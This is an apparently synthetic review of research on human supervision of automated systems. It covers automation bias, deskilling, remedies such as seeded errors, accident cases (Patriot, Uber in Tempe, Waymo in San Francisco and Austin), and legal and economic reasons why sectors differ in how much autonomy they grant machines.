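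Drivers who are allowed to look away from the road need time to take back control. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports that 26 drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control after a non-urgent request. At 108 km/h, a car travels between 57 and 771 metres in that time. People respond faster in an emergency, but a designer has to plan for the slowest drivers, and for drivers who may not steer well at first after taking the wheel.

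In hospitals, the change in behaviour takes longer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software flagged, but by the second year only 12%. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, with no change in reading speed or patient deaths.

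The lower rejection rate may mean that radiologists learned to trust a good tool, or that they stopped checking it. Unchanged mortality is reassuring but not decisive, because many other things affect whether a patient dies. Independent experts could settle the question by rereading a sample of the scans on which radiologists accepted the tool's flags each year. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots and others accepted nearly all of them, so how closely the tool was supervised also depended on who was on duty.

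Working with a model may also erode the skill needed to supervise it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors did without AI before and after their four Polish centres introduced software for spotting polyps. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the software was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after (a difference of 6 percentage points, 95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

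This is worrying because the fall was large and quick. But the study was observational, and the mix of patients or the doctors' workload may have changed at the same time. It also doesn't show whether the loss lasts or whether regular practice without the software would prevent it. Researchers could test that in a trial by assigning some doctors to work unaided one day a week.

### Which remedies work

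Explanations are the most popular remedy, but on their own they have done little. The nurses' software could highlight the data relevant to each patient's condition, but Rayo told Ohio State University that the red bar showing its prediction "swept everything else away". Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect across the experiments they pooled.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think those experiments tested explanations unfairly. The typical experiment had 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. They reanalysed the same studies and found that explanations without feedback were associated with worse results than the better of the human and the AI working alone (g = −0.31). Explanations with feedback tended to be associated with better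 results (g = 0.30, though the interval includes zero). This is plausible, because people can't learn which explanations to trust if they never find out the answer. But none of the studies randomised feedback, so other differences between them could explain the result. Feedback is also hard to provide in some of the jobs that need it most. A radiologist may wait two years for an interval cancer to appear, whereas a grid forecaster learns the answer the next day.

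Showing the model's uncertainty has a similarly weak record. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of displaying confidence. The radiologists in Agarwal's study saw the AI's probabilities, and the uncertain predictions worsened their performance. Hiding predictions in the middle range might therefore help more than displaying them carefully.

Another remedy is to ask for the supervisor's judgment before showing the model's, as PRAIM does with its safety-net alert. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several designs of this kind on 199 people, including requiring an initial answer and delaying the AI's advice. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants liked them least. In one version of the X-ray experiment, radiologists saw the AI's prediction only after reading the image unaided, and Agarwal and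 colleagues found no evidence that the order affected diagnostic quality. Asking first still records the supervisor's initial judgment, so managers can see how often the model changes people's minds.

Making corrections easy is a more ordinary measure with better evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra effort. If a hospital or bank lets supervisors approve a result with one click but requires a written justification to reject it, it gives them an incentive to agree, because agreeing saves time.

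Seeded errors are wrong outputs that managers insert on purpose. Airport software does something similar by adding images of weapons to baggage scans. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) found in the laboratory that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, reduced misses when targets became rare again. Seeding also measures c directly. If a supervisor catches 80 of 100 seeded errors, the true share is probably between about 71% and 87%. The seeded errors must resemble real ones, or the result will overstate the supervisor's performance, and staff must remove every seeded error before it affects a patient or a plant. Managers should also check that f has not risen, since people who expect planted errors may start to reject correct outputs.

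The effects of training are harder to judge. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. If knowledge causes this pattern, a one-hour course could make supervisors worse by raising their confidence without improving their judgment.

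The later *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) looks more encouraging. It compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with members of the public who had attended university. According to Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), the 236 cadets were less than half as likely as the 702 civilians to accept a wrong AI answer. The comparison does not establish the headline's claim about training, because people were not assigned to West Point at random. The academy selects its students, and they may have been more careful before they arrived.

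In a randomised trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), however, incorrect advice from a large language model lowered the diagnostic scores of doctors trained in AI. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training. Those who received only correct advice scored about 85%, while those who received errors in half the cases scored about 73%. The trial had no untrained group, so it could not test whether training reduced the harm, but training did not remove it.

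### What supervisors know that the model does not

The best argument for human oversight is that supervisors often have information the model lacks. In Agarwal's experiment, the clinical history brought radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the specialists' standard, while the AI's predictions made no significant difference. An ideal combination of the radiologist's reading and the AI's prediction would have ranked a sick patient above a healthy one 88% of the time, compared with 85% for the AI alone.

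Laboratory tasks leave out much of this information. A nurse can see that a patient has turned grey, ask how he feels and call a colleague, but a student looking at a chart on a screen cannot. Berger and colleagues report a stronger objection from Jessica Hullman and her co-authors, who argue that some experiments do not give even an ideally rational participant enough information to find the right answer. Failing to catch an error in such a task is therefore poor evidence of human bias.

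Experiments also rarely include days when the model fails. In the earlier example, the supervisor raises the error rate from 1% to 2.1%. Suppose that on some days a faulty sensor makes the model wrong 20% of the time. If the supervisor still catches 90% of errors and reverses 2% of correct answers, the error rate on those days falls from 20% to 3.6%. The supervisor then reduces errors overall if the sensor is faulty on more than about one day in 16. If faults are rarer, it would be better for the supervisor to step in only on the days they occur, but someone or something has to recognise those days.

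Agarwal and colleagues calculated that either the AI or the radiologist should decide most cases alone, because radiologists are bad at combining the AI's assessment with their own. Such errors are the reason for dividing the work instead of sharing every decision. If radiologists combined the two assessments correctly, many more patients would benefit from a radiologist with AI assistance. There is still little direct evidence that dividing the work helps. Only 3 of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, and their average gain (g = 0.22) could easily be due to chance.

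## Accident investigations

Accident investigators study supervisors who were doing their actual jobs, whereas experiments on supervisors put nobody in danger. Investigators can also often obtain sensor logs, video and company records that researchers never see. The four cases here involve a missile crew that trusted a wrong classification, a test driver who looked at her phone, a remote help centre that received more requests than it could answer, and a remote worker who gave a wrong answer.

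### Patriot missiles, 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq its task was to shoot down ballistic missiles, but crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

One aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait at night. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which reconstructed the events:

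1. The Tornado began its descent. Patriot's computer classified targets partly by flight path, and its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to cover the many types in use worldwide. The descending aircraft met them.
2. A symbol on the crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.
3. The battery sent the aircraft an encrypted "friend or foe" query and got no reply. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, which the airmen did not know about.
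4. A second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used might have identified the Tornado, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment.
5. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired.

The crew followed their rules of engagement, but they could have held fire. The inquiry concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The crew could not have known that, and waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real. The US Army trained Patriot crews to fire early and trust the system, and this crew's training had not focused on false alarms.

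The crew also had little to check the screen against. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of air traffic. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had causal power but poor epistemic access. The inquiry listed eight contributory factors and found that a working transponder would by itself have prevented the attack.

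The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance across the whole campaign. It considered the missile defence a substantial success because the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. If the system mistook one flight in 4,500 for a missile, it would produce about nine false alarms, and a crew that trusted every alert would be wrong half the time.

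The board described Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic, which suits a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to airspace with many friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator control, but this alone would have done little to protect the Tornado, because the crew already made the decision to fire. The board also recommended repairing the friend-or-foe system and sharing information between air defence units, which would have given the crew a better basis for that decision.

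Later accounts emphasise different causes. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that the general who requested an Army review was worried about crews' "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation". Hawley (2017), a psychologist who led the Army's work on the problem, describes a complex mix of human and machine failures. *Machine Failing* (2024) gives a central role to software choices by procurement officials and contractors. A lack of vigilance is a weak explanation for the loss of the Tornado, because the crew that fired on it were watching the screen and acted within the minute they had. Misplaced trust is a better explanation, but the Army had taught the crew to trust the system.

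Patriot applied programmed criteria, so the case is evidence about supervision and not about learned models.

### Uber's test car, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Software was driving the car, and a safety driver was assigned to supervise it and could override it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

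| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | – | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects an object and labels it a vehicle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Labels it a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Labels it "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
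| 1.2 | Labels it a bicycle, fully in the car's path, and holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | – | Takes the wheel |

Uber's software tracked the woman for more than five seconds without identifying that she was crossing. Each time it changed her label, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object. It also predicted that any object labelled "other" would stay where it was. Uber's engineers had made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company's drivers regularly encountered them and trained for them.

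Uber added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. In an emergency, the software waited while it rechecked the hazard or the driver took over, but it did not alert the driver when the pause began. If hard braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the software did not brake hard to soften the impact.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency brake, which Uber disabled during self-driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but in a British research centre's track test, the standard car also either avoided a dummy or slowed considerably. Uber had switched off something close to an independent runtime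 monitor without fully replacing it.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. The driver had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She said she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed no input from her at the time.

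The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system as the probable cause of the Uber test vehicle's crash in Arizona. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and lack of adequate measures against their complacency, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

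The findings about Uber are more useful for preventing another crash. The company relied on the driver as its main safeguard in emergencies, yet about five months before the crash it had removed the second person from its test cars. It had cameras facing the drivers but rarely reviewed the video. Its occasional checks still caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule in under a year, so managers had reason to expect more violations.

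The NTSB called the driver's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. This is plausible because she had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. But one crash is not enough to distinguish complacency from ordinary rule-breaking. Experiments in which drivers hit obstacles while watching the road are better evidence that automation itself impairs people's responses.

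When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and installed a camera system that alerted drivers who looked away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking system active and stopped suppressing braking by its own system.

### San Francisco's power cut, 2025

A fire at an electrical substation on 20 December 2025 cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Information about Waymo's difficulties during the outage comes mainly from the company and a city hearing, so it is less independent than the findings of an NTSB investigation.

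Waymo cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they should proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, but their requests for confirmation created a backlog, and cars waited for answers at intersections and in traffic lanes. During the peak of the outage, they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the affected area. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, someone had to retrieve it.

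The delays affected people outside the cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. An emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its answers to hotline calls.

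A small calculation shows how suddenly such a queue can form. Suppose 70 agents take 20 seconds per answer, so that they can deal with 210 requests a minute, and 1,000 cars in the dark area each drive for two minutes between requests. Once every agent is busy, the average time from request to answer is

1,000 ÷ 210 − 2 ≈ 2.8 minutes.

If the cars drove for five minutes between requests, they would send at most 200 a minute, and most of the delay would disappear. Waymo would need about 170 agents to keep up with cars that each send a request every two minutes.

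Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark intersections more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some of the company's precautionary human checks. Whether that is safe depends on how often the workers' answers had changed what a car did at a dark signal. If they almost never did, the checks mostly caused delay. Waymo told the hearing that it had also improved staffing for major incidents, but gave no numbers.

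Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stalls looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The cars' design also mattered, because they relied on being able to stop and wait. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the jams show why the industry's definition of a safe fallback state needs a minimum standard. A car stopped in a traffic lane may be safe for its passengers but endanger a patient in an ambulance behind it.

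From July 2026, a California law required driverless car companies to let first responders reach a person by phone within 30 seconds. The law would help a dispatcher report a blocked road, but it doesn't limit how long a car may wait for advice.

### A school bus in Austin, 2026

The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. Its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo car approaching a school bus from the opposite direction. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, so Texas law required drivers to stop.

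The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The car sent a remote agent the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth vehicle passed before the agent answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and another vehicle followed it. There was no crash.

The car had stopped correctly, but human advice then led it to do the wrong thing. In the formula for supervision, this is an error that the supervisor added. The car was stationary and could have waited, so time was not obviously short. The agent was in Michigan, so the senator's concern about agents in the Philippines does not explain the mistake.

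The preliminary account does not describe what the agent could see. The wording of the question may have contributed, since "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Waymo could ask about the bus and its signals separately, or require two agents to agree before a car passes a possible school bus, because a mistaken "No" could kill a child and a mistaken "Yes" would only delay the car briefly.

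Waymo's cars were illegally passing stopped school buses well before this answer. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year when Waymo issued a recall in December. Waymo said that a software problem had contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a bus and then proceeding. Five of the incidents happened in November, after a software update meant to fix the problem. The school district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times, but the company refused. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026) describes another pass on 25 March. Software apparently caused many of the other incidents, so the January case alone is weak evidence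 that remote agents were the main problem.

### Different failures, different remedies

| Case | What the supervisor lacked | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Independent information about the target | About a minute |
| Tempe | Attention to the road | 2–4 seconds |
| San Francisco | Enough colleagues to share the requests | No fixed limit, but waiting cars blocked traffic |
| Austin | A correct reading of the scene (preliminary) | No fixed limit known |

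More time to intervene did not guarantee better supervision. The Tempe driver had the least time, yet an attentive person could probably have prevented that crash. The Patriot crew paid attention for a minute and still fired.

A remedy for one of these failures can be useless or harmful in another. Gaze tracking might have helped in Tempe, but the Patriot crew were already looking at their screen. Having two agents check every answer might have prevented the Austin mistake, but during the San Francisco power cut it would have doubled the agents' work. A company could limit double-checking to questions where a wrong answer might kill someone, if its software can recognise those questions.

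The cases also differ in how the systems handled uncertainty. Uber's software relabelled the pedestrian repeatedly for several seconds but did not alert the driver until 0.2 seconds before impact. Waymo's cars stopped and requested help. To do the same from 44 mph, Uber's car would have had to start slowing while its classification of what was ahead was still uncertain.

### Errors that supervisors caught

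Accident reports cannot show how often supervision fails, because they leave out the errors that supervisors caught. Ten accidents could result from 1,000 machine errors of which supervisors caught 990, or from 20 errors of which they caught 10. The accident files could look the same in both cases, although the supervisors performed far better in the first. Investigators of the Patriot shootdowns knew how many sorties coalition aircraft had flown, but to measure the crews' performance they would also have needed to know how many times the crews held fire on a false alarm.

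Incidents are also reported unevenly. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Austin's reports exist mainly because its school buses carry enforcement cameras. A city without cameras could have just as many illegal passes and far fewer reports. Five of the six vehicles that passed the Austin bus on 12 January were ordinary passenger vehicles, but one morning on one street is too little data to show whether Waymo or human drivers break this law more often.

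Hindsight affects how investigators judge what people did. In the Patriot case, they know the object on the screen was a Tornado and can work backwards to each clue that might have identified it. The crew saw those clues alongside others that pointed to a missile. Investigators can reduce the effect of hindsight by testing what another person could have done with the same information. In Tempe, police and the NTSB returned to the road at night to check how far away a driver could see a pedestrian.

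Companies could record successful interventions as well as crashes. After a driver took over from Uber's software, the car's tablet showed two buttons, one for a potentially hazardous situation and one for unusual but harmless behaviour. Reviewers could check those labels against video and count both the hazards drivers caught and those they missed. These counts would give a much better estimate of how well supervision works than crash reports alone.

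## Legal, economic and historical studies: why sectors differ

After an accident somebody has to answer for it, and whoever that is has a strong interest in how much a machine may do alone. Safety evidence may therefore not be the only reason why one industry lets a model act and another keeps it as an adviser. There are four main explanations:

- Technical: engineers confine a model where nobody can show that it is reliable enough. The limits should then loosen once good evidence exists.
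- Institutional: liability, professional licences and payment decide. Two equally reliable systems could then have very different careers.
- Symbolic: an organisation keeps a person to take the blame or to make the system look acceptable. That person would have little real power to prevent harm.
- Transitional: supervision recedes as a good record builds up, and what looks like a difference between sectors is partly a difference in age.

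All four can be partly true, so the most useful cases are those in which they predict different things.

### A person to carry the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compared human operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In her account, the nearest operator takes the blame for a failure they only partly controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

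One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the core, and the indirect reading was misleading. The operators concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed "human error", although managers had ignored recurring faults and designers had left out the gauge.

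Uber's 2018 crash in Tempe is a more recent case. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, notes that Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, even though federal investigators found serious faults in how the company ran its tests.

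These cases are good evidence about who gets blamed, but weaker evidence about why the person was there. Elish acknowledges that a crumple zone can arise by accident. The Tempe driver had working brakes and enough time to use them, so her job was not a mere formality.

A job is purely symbolic when the person doing it cannot improve the result. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) analyses an operator whose alarm system is so much better than his judgment that he should always follow it. His causal contribution is then zero, but others may still hold him responsible when the alarm is wrong. The Israeli officer who called himself "a stamp of approval" described a similar job.

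Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, makes a related argument about legitimacy. He examined 41 policies on government algorithms, such as those that advise judges on bail, and concluded that most research suggests people cannot do the oversight the policies require. The policies then do harm, because promising human review makes it easier to adopt a faulty tool and to blame junior staff for its errors.

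Green's conclusion is too sweeping for medicine, where people with AI usually do better than people alone, but his remedy is still good. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to publish evidence that its proposed oversight works and win public approval. A hospital could produce this evidence by deliberately inserting errors and checking whether staff catch them.

The symbolic explanation is weakest for driverless taxis, because if Waymo mainly wanted someone to blame, it would have kept a driver in the car.

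### What jurors expect of doctors

Under US malpractice law, doctors are liable for their mistakes whether or not they used AI, and software companies face little liability, according to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026). Experiments on potential jurors suggest that this may encourage doctors to take a model's advice, although some legal scholars expected it to discourage them.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four stories in which a doctor accepts or rejects a model's advice and the patient is harmed. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany. In the stories, the patient has ovarian cancer, and the model recommends either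 the standard dose of chemotherapy or a non-standard one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. The table rearranges the American averages by the dose the patient received.

| Dose the doctor gave | The model had recommended it | The model had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

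Among these Americans, agreeing with the model added 0.42 points whether or not the dose was standard, slightly more than the 0.29 points added by giving the standard dose. German courts rely on medical experts instead of juries, but the 248 German doctors in the study also rated a colleague who rejected standard advice lower (5.31) than one who accepted it (6.03).

Studies of radiologists support the same conclusion. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which mock jurors were more likely to side with the patient if the radiologist missed a brain bleed that AI had found. When both had missed it, half of the jurors sided with the patient, but only a third did so when told how often the tool's all-clears were wrong. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports a later experiment in which the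 radiologist rejected the tool's flag of a bleed. 75% of jurors blamed a radiologist who had read the scan once, compared with 53% for one who had read it both before and after seeing the flag.

If a radiologist rejects 100 of a machine's warnings and is right about 97, those 97 patients avoid needless tests and will probably never hear about it. The other three may sue, and their lawyers can show the jury a correct warning that the radiologist dismissed. Liability therefore keeps a doctor in charge but gives that doctor a reason to agree with the machine, which makes the supervision less useful. This evidence comes from verdicts on invented cases, though, and records of real claims would be better.

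### Makers that accept liability

When no doctor reads the result, the maker may take on the liability. Abramoff, Tobey and Char include this in their definition of autonomous medical AI in *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*. Abramoff founded the company behind LumineticsCore, eye-screening software that reports results without a doctor, and the company accepts liability by contract. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement exceptional. By contrast, Stanford Law School notes that Doctronic, which renews prescriptions in Utah, disclaims liability in its terms of service.

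Responsibility for a car crash also depends on whether anyone was supposed to be driving. Tesla's Autopilot requires the driver to keep watching the road. In August 2025 a Florida jury assigned a third of the responsibility for a fatal crash involving Autopilot to Tesla and two-thirds to the driver, who had been reaching for his phone. A driverless taxi has no driver to share the blame, so injured people can seek compensation from the company that runs it. Volvo promised in 2015 to accept full liability for its cars in autonomous mode. In Britain, the insurer of a self-driving car must compensate the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the maker.

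A company can sensibly make such a promise if it knows its error rate well enough to estimate the cost. The same problem arises in negligence law. Htin discusses the Learned Hand formula, which American courts often use, under which a company is negligent if it omits a precaution and

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the loss.

Suppose a second safety driver costs $100,000 a year and a fatal crash would cost $20 million. The company should pay for the second driver if the chance that the driver prevents a fatal crash in a given year is above one in 200. For a new learned system, nobody may know whether that chance is one in 50 or one in 5,000, so the legal answer depends on the same missing evidence as the engineering answer.

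The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, deals with part of this difficulty by changing who must prove what. According to Htin, if a system is so complex that a victim would find it excessively difficult to prove how it caused the harm, the court presumes the link and the maker has to rebut it. This gives makers a reason to keep good logs, but it could also lead them to insist on a human supervisor whom they can blame.

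### Paying for an eye test that no doctor reads

Autonomous eye screening is a good test of whether payment determines adoption. CRSToday's *AI Beyond the Clinic* explains that since January 2021 American clinics have had a billing code, 92229, for a retinal test that software interprets without a physician. The technology had regulatory approval, its maker accepted liability, and the code gave insurers a way to pay.

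Clinics' use of AI to detect diabetic retinopathy barely changed between 2021 and 2023, according to *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Hutton, 2024), which reports on the records of nearly five million Americans with diabetes. Clinics used the billing code for AI-based detection 58 times per 100,000 patients in 2021 and 58.6 times in 2023. Meanwhile, remote reading of retinal photographs by people almost tripled, so clinics had not lost interest in screening.

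The fee may be too small. AEYE Health, which sells a competing product, puts the average payment in 2025 at about $45 to $55. A practice that tests 200 patients a year would collect around $10,000 and would have to pay for a camera, staff time and the software out of that. A large clinic could cover those costs more easily than a family doctor.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, studied a wider range of paid AI services among 16 million privately insured adults. Use grew from 335 services in 2018 to 6,939 in 2023, but three-quarters of the total was a single test that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan. Much hospital software has no billing code of its own and does not appear in these claims. Hospitals can therefore adopt AI without a billing code, and a code alone is not enough to make clinics use it.

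Britain's national screening programmes do not depend on a fee for each test, and people still do most of the grading there. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes an evaluation of eight products on about 200,000 English screening visits. The products detected 95.8% to 99.5% of the most dangerous cases, compared with 96.4% for the first human grader. The best product would have removed 77% of visits from the graders' queue. Scotland has used automated triage since 2011, but England and most other national programmes have not adopted it.

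The technical explanation is weak here, because the software matched people at finding dangerous disease. It is still partly right, because the eight products gave false alarms for between 4% and 61% of patients with no visible disease, and these results came out only in 2025. A programme that waited for the results was being careful and may yet adopt one of the products.

### Sedasys: approved, then withdrawn

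Sedasys was a machine that gave patients the sedative propofol during colonoscopies and similar examinations, which an anaesthesia specialist usually does in the United States. It monitored breathing, heart rate, oxygen and responsiveness, and had alarms and safety locks. It relied on programmed rules, so it is evidence about automation in general.

The FDA rejected Sedasys in 2010 over safety concerns and approved it in May 2013, but only for healthy or mildly ill adults. AORN's *The Sinking of Sedasys* (2024) says that an anaesthesia provider also had to be on call, and that doctors were unsure whether "on call" meant in the room or just in the building. Four hospitals took part in the first launch. The manufacturer, a division of Johnson & Johnson, withdrew the machine in 2016 and denied that safety was the reason.

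The payment rules were a serious obstacle. Sedasys cost $150 to $200 per patient, compared with $600 to $2,000 for a specialist. But the specialist billed the insurer separately, while the hospital had to pay for the machine out of its fixed fee for the procedure. Replacing specialists for 1,000 patients would therefore have saved insurers at least $600,000 and cost the hospital up to $200,000.

*Case study*, from the US government statistics agency NCSES, attributes the failure of Sedasys to weak demand, opposition from the American Society of Anesthesiologists and the narrow range of permitted uses. Fear of lawsuits may have contributed. One hospital had used Sedasys in more than 8,000 procedures and was pleased with it.

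This is the clearest case for the institutional explanation, because the regulator had accepted the machine and at least some users liked it. Even so, the causes are hard to separate, because the FDA restricted the machine to healthier patients for safety reasons, which shrank the market. The transitional explanation fits poorly, since the device left the market before it could build much of a record.

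### From five people in the cockpit to two

Around 1950 a long-distance airliner could carry two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better radios and navigation equipment made the navigator and radio operator unnecessary. The engineer, who watched the engines, fuel and electrical systems, stayed longer, partly because unions fought for a third crew member. In 1981 a US presidential task force concluded that two pilots could safely fly new airliners such as the Boeing 767. By 1989 even a new version of the 747 needed only two pilots.

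The removal of the flight engineer is the best historical support for the transitional explanation, but it took more than the passage of time. Manufacturers automated the engineer's tasks with equipment that could be checked by conventional methods, and smaller jets had already flown for years with two pilots. Both pilots also remained, so each could still catch the other's mistakes.

Removing one of them is harder. Aircraft makers have proposed that during the cruise one pilot could fly while the other sleeps, for two hours or more at a time. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, studied the idea for EASA using surveys, interviews and flight simulators. They concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate the same level of safety as with two pilots, for three main reasons:

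- A colleague notices that a pilot has become incapacitated after about 90 seconds on average, and may spot subtle signs such as sweating or illogical actions. Existing sensors are less accurate.
- A person who has just woken up may think poorly for up to 35 minutes. An airliner at 900 km/h covers 525 kilometres in that time.
- A pilot alone has nobody to check his or her decisions. In one simulator session, the pilot flying chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned.

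The simulator mistake is slight evidence against the symbolic explanation, because the second pilot did useful work. The study did not show that such flights would be dangerous. Manufacturers had withheld details of the systems meant to support the lone pilot, so the researchers could not assess them. The researchers also expected no real economic benefit unless regulators changed the limits on pilots' working hours.

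AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports a similar conclusion for flights with only one pilot aboard, given today's cockpits. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that EASA had already postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, doubts that these problems can ever be solved. It has an interest in protecting pilots' jobs, but the research supports its position on current technology.

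Human oversight can also increase after it has been reduced. Waymo put specialists back behind the wheel for freeway testing, and the review of the Patriot shootdowns called for more operator control.

### Comparing the sectors

The table summarises conditions in seven uses of automation. The entries are judgments based on the evidence in earlier sections, and conditions vary within each row.

| Use | Time to act | Can a mistake be undone? | Feedback | Exposure for testing | Staff shortage | Loss of communications | Enemy | Role of learned models |
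|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | Days | Sometimes, at the next round | Up to two years | Large | Yes | Minor | No | Advisory and triage; unread scans newly certified |
| Diabetic eye screening | Weeks | Often, at the next test | Months or years | Large | Yes | Minor | No | Triage, in some places without a doctor |
| Grid forecasting | Hours | Usually, with reserves | Next day | Large | Some | Manageable | Hackers | Advisory |
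| Driverless taxis | Seconds | No | Immediate for crashes | Large for injuries | Wages matter more | Car must cope alone | No | Direct control |
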